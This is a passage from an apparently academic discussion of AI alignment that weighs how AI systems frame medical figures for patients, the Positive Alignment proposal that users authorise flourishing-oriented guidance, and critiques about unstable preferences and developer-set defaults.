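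Fixed standards keep framing from affecting many questions, which is a considerable strength. But they leave the patient's question open, because the survival and mortality figures are equally accurate and honest. Kazeev and Phan even allow an AI the same freedom as an honest doctor in "framing, emphasis, staging of information". They measure competence by the user's own goal, so the AI still has to ask the patient how she weighs an early death against a longer life, and her answer may depend on which figures she heard. They also defend the floor as what people want from AI when they reflect, which may well be right, but this defence favours people's reflective answers over what they reward in the moment.

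In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI should help people flourish, not just avoid harm. They accept that a good life differs between people and cultures, and want users and communities to choose the goals for themselves. Some users might want an AI that simply follows instructions, while others might want one that holds them to their long-term aims. *Positive Alignment* treats the second kind as acceptable guidance if the user authorised it and as paternalism if the developer imposed it.

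This approach avoids having to combine everyone's wishes into one answer, at least where one person's choice does not affect others. However, Ghafouri and colleagues warn that tailoring an AI to each person presupposes that people have stable preferences. The approach also depends heavily on the moment of authorisation, when the user has to choose between obedience and guidance. Few people have settled views on higher-level questions of this kind, and the developer decides how to describe the two options and which one is the default.
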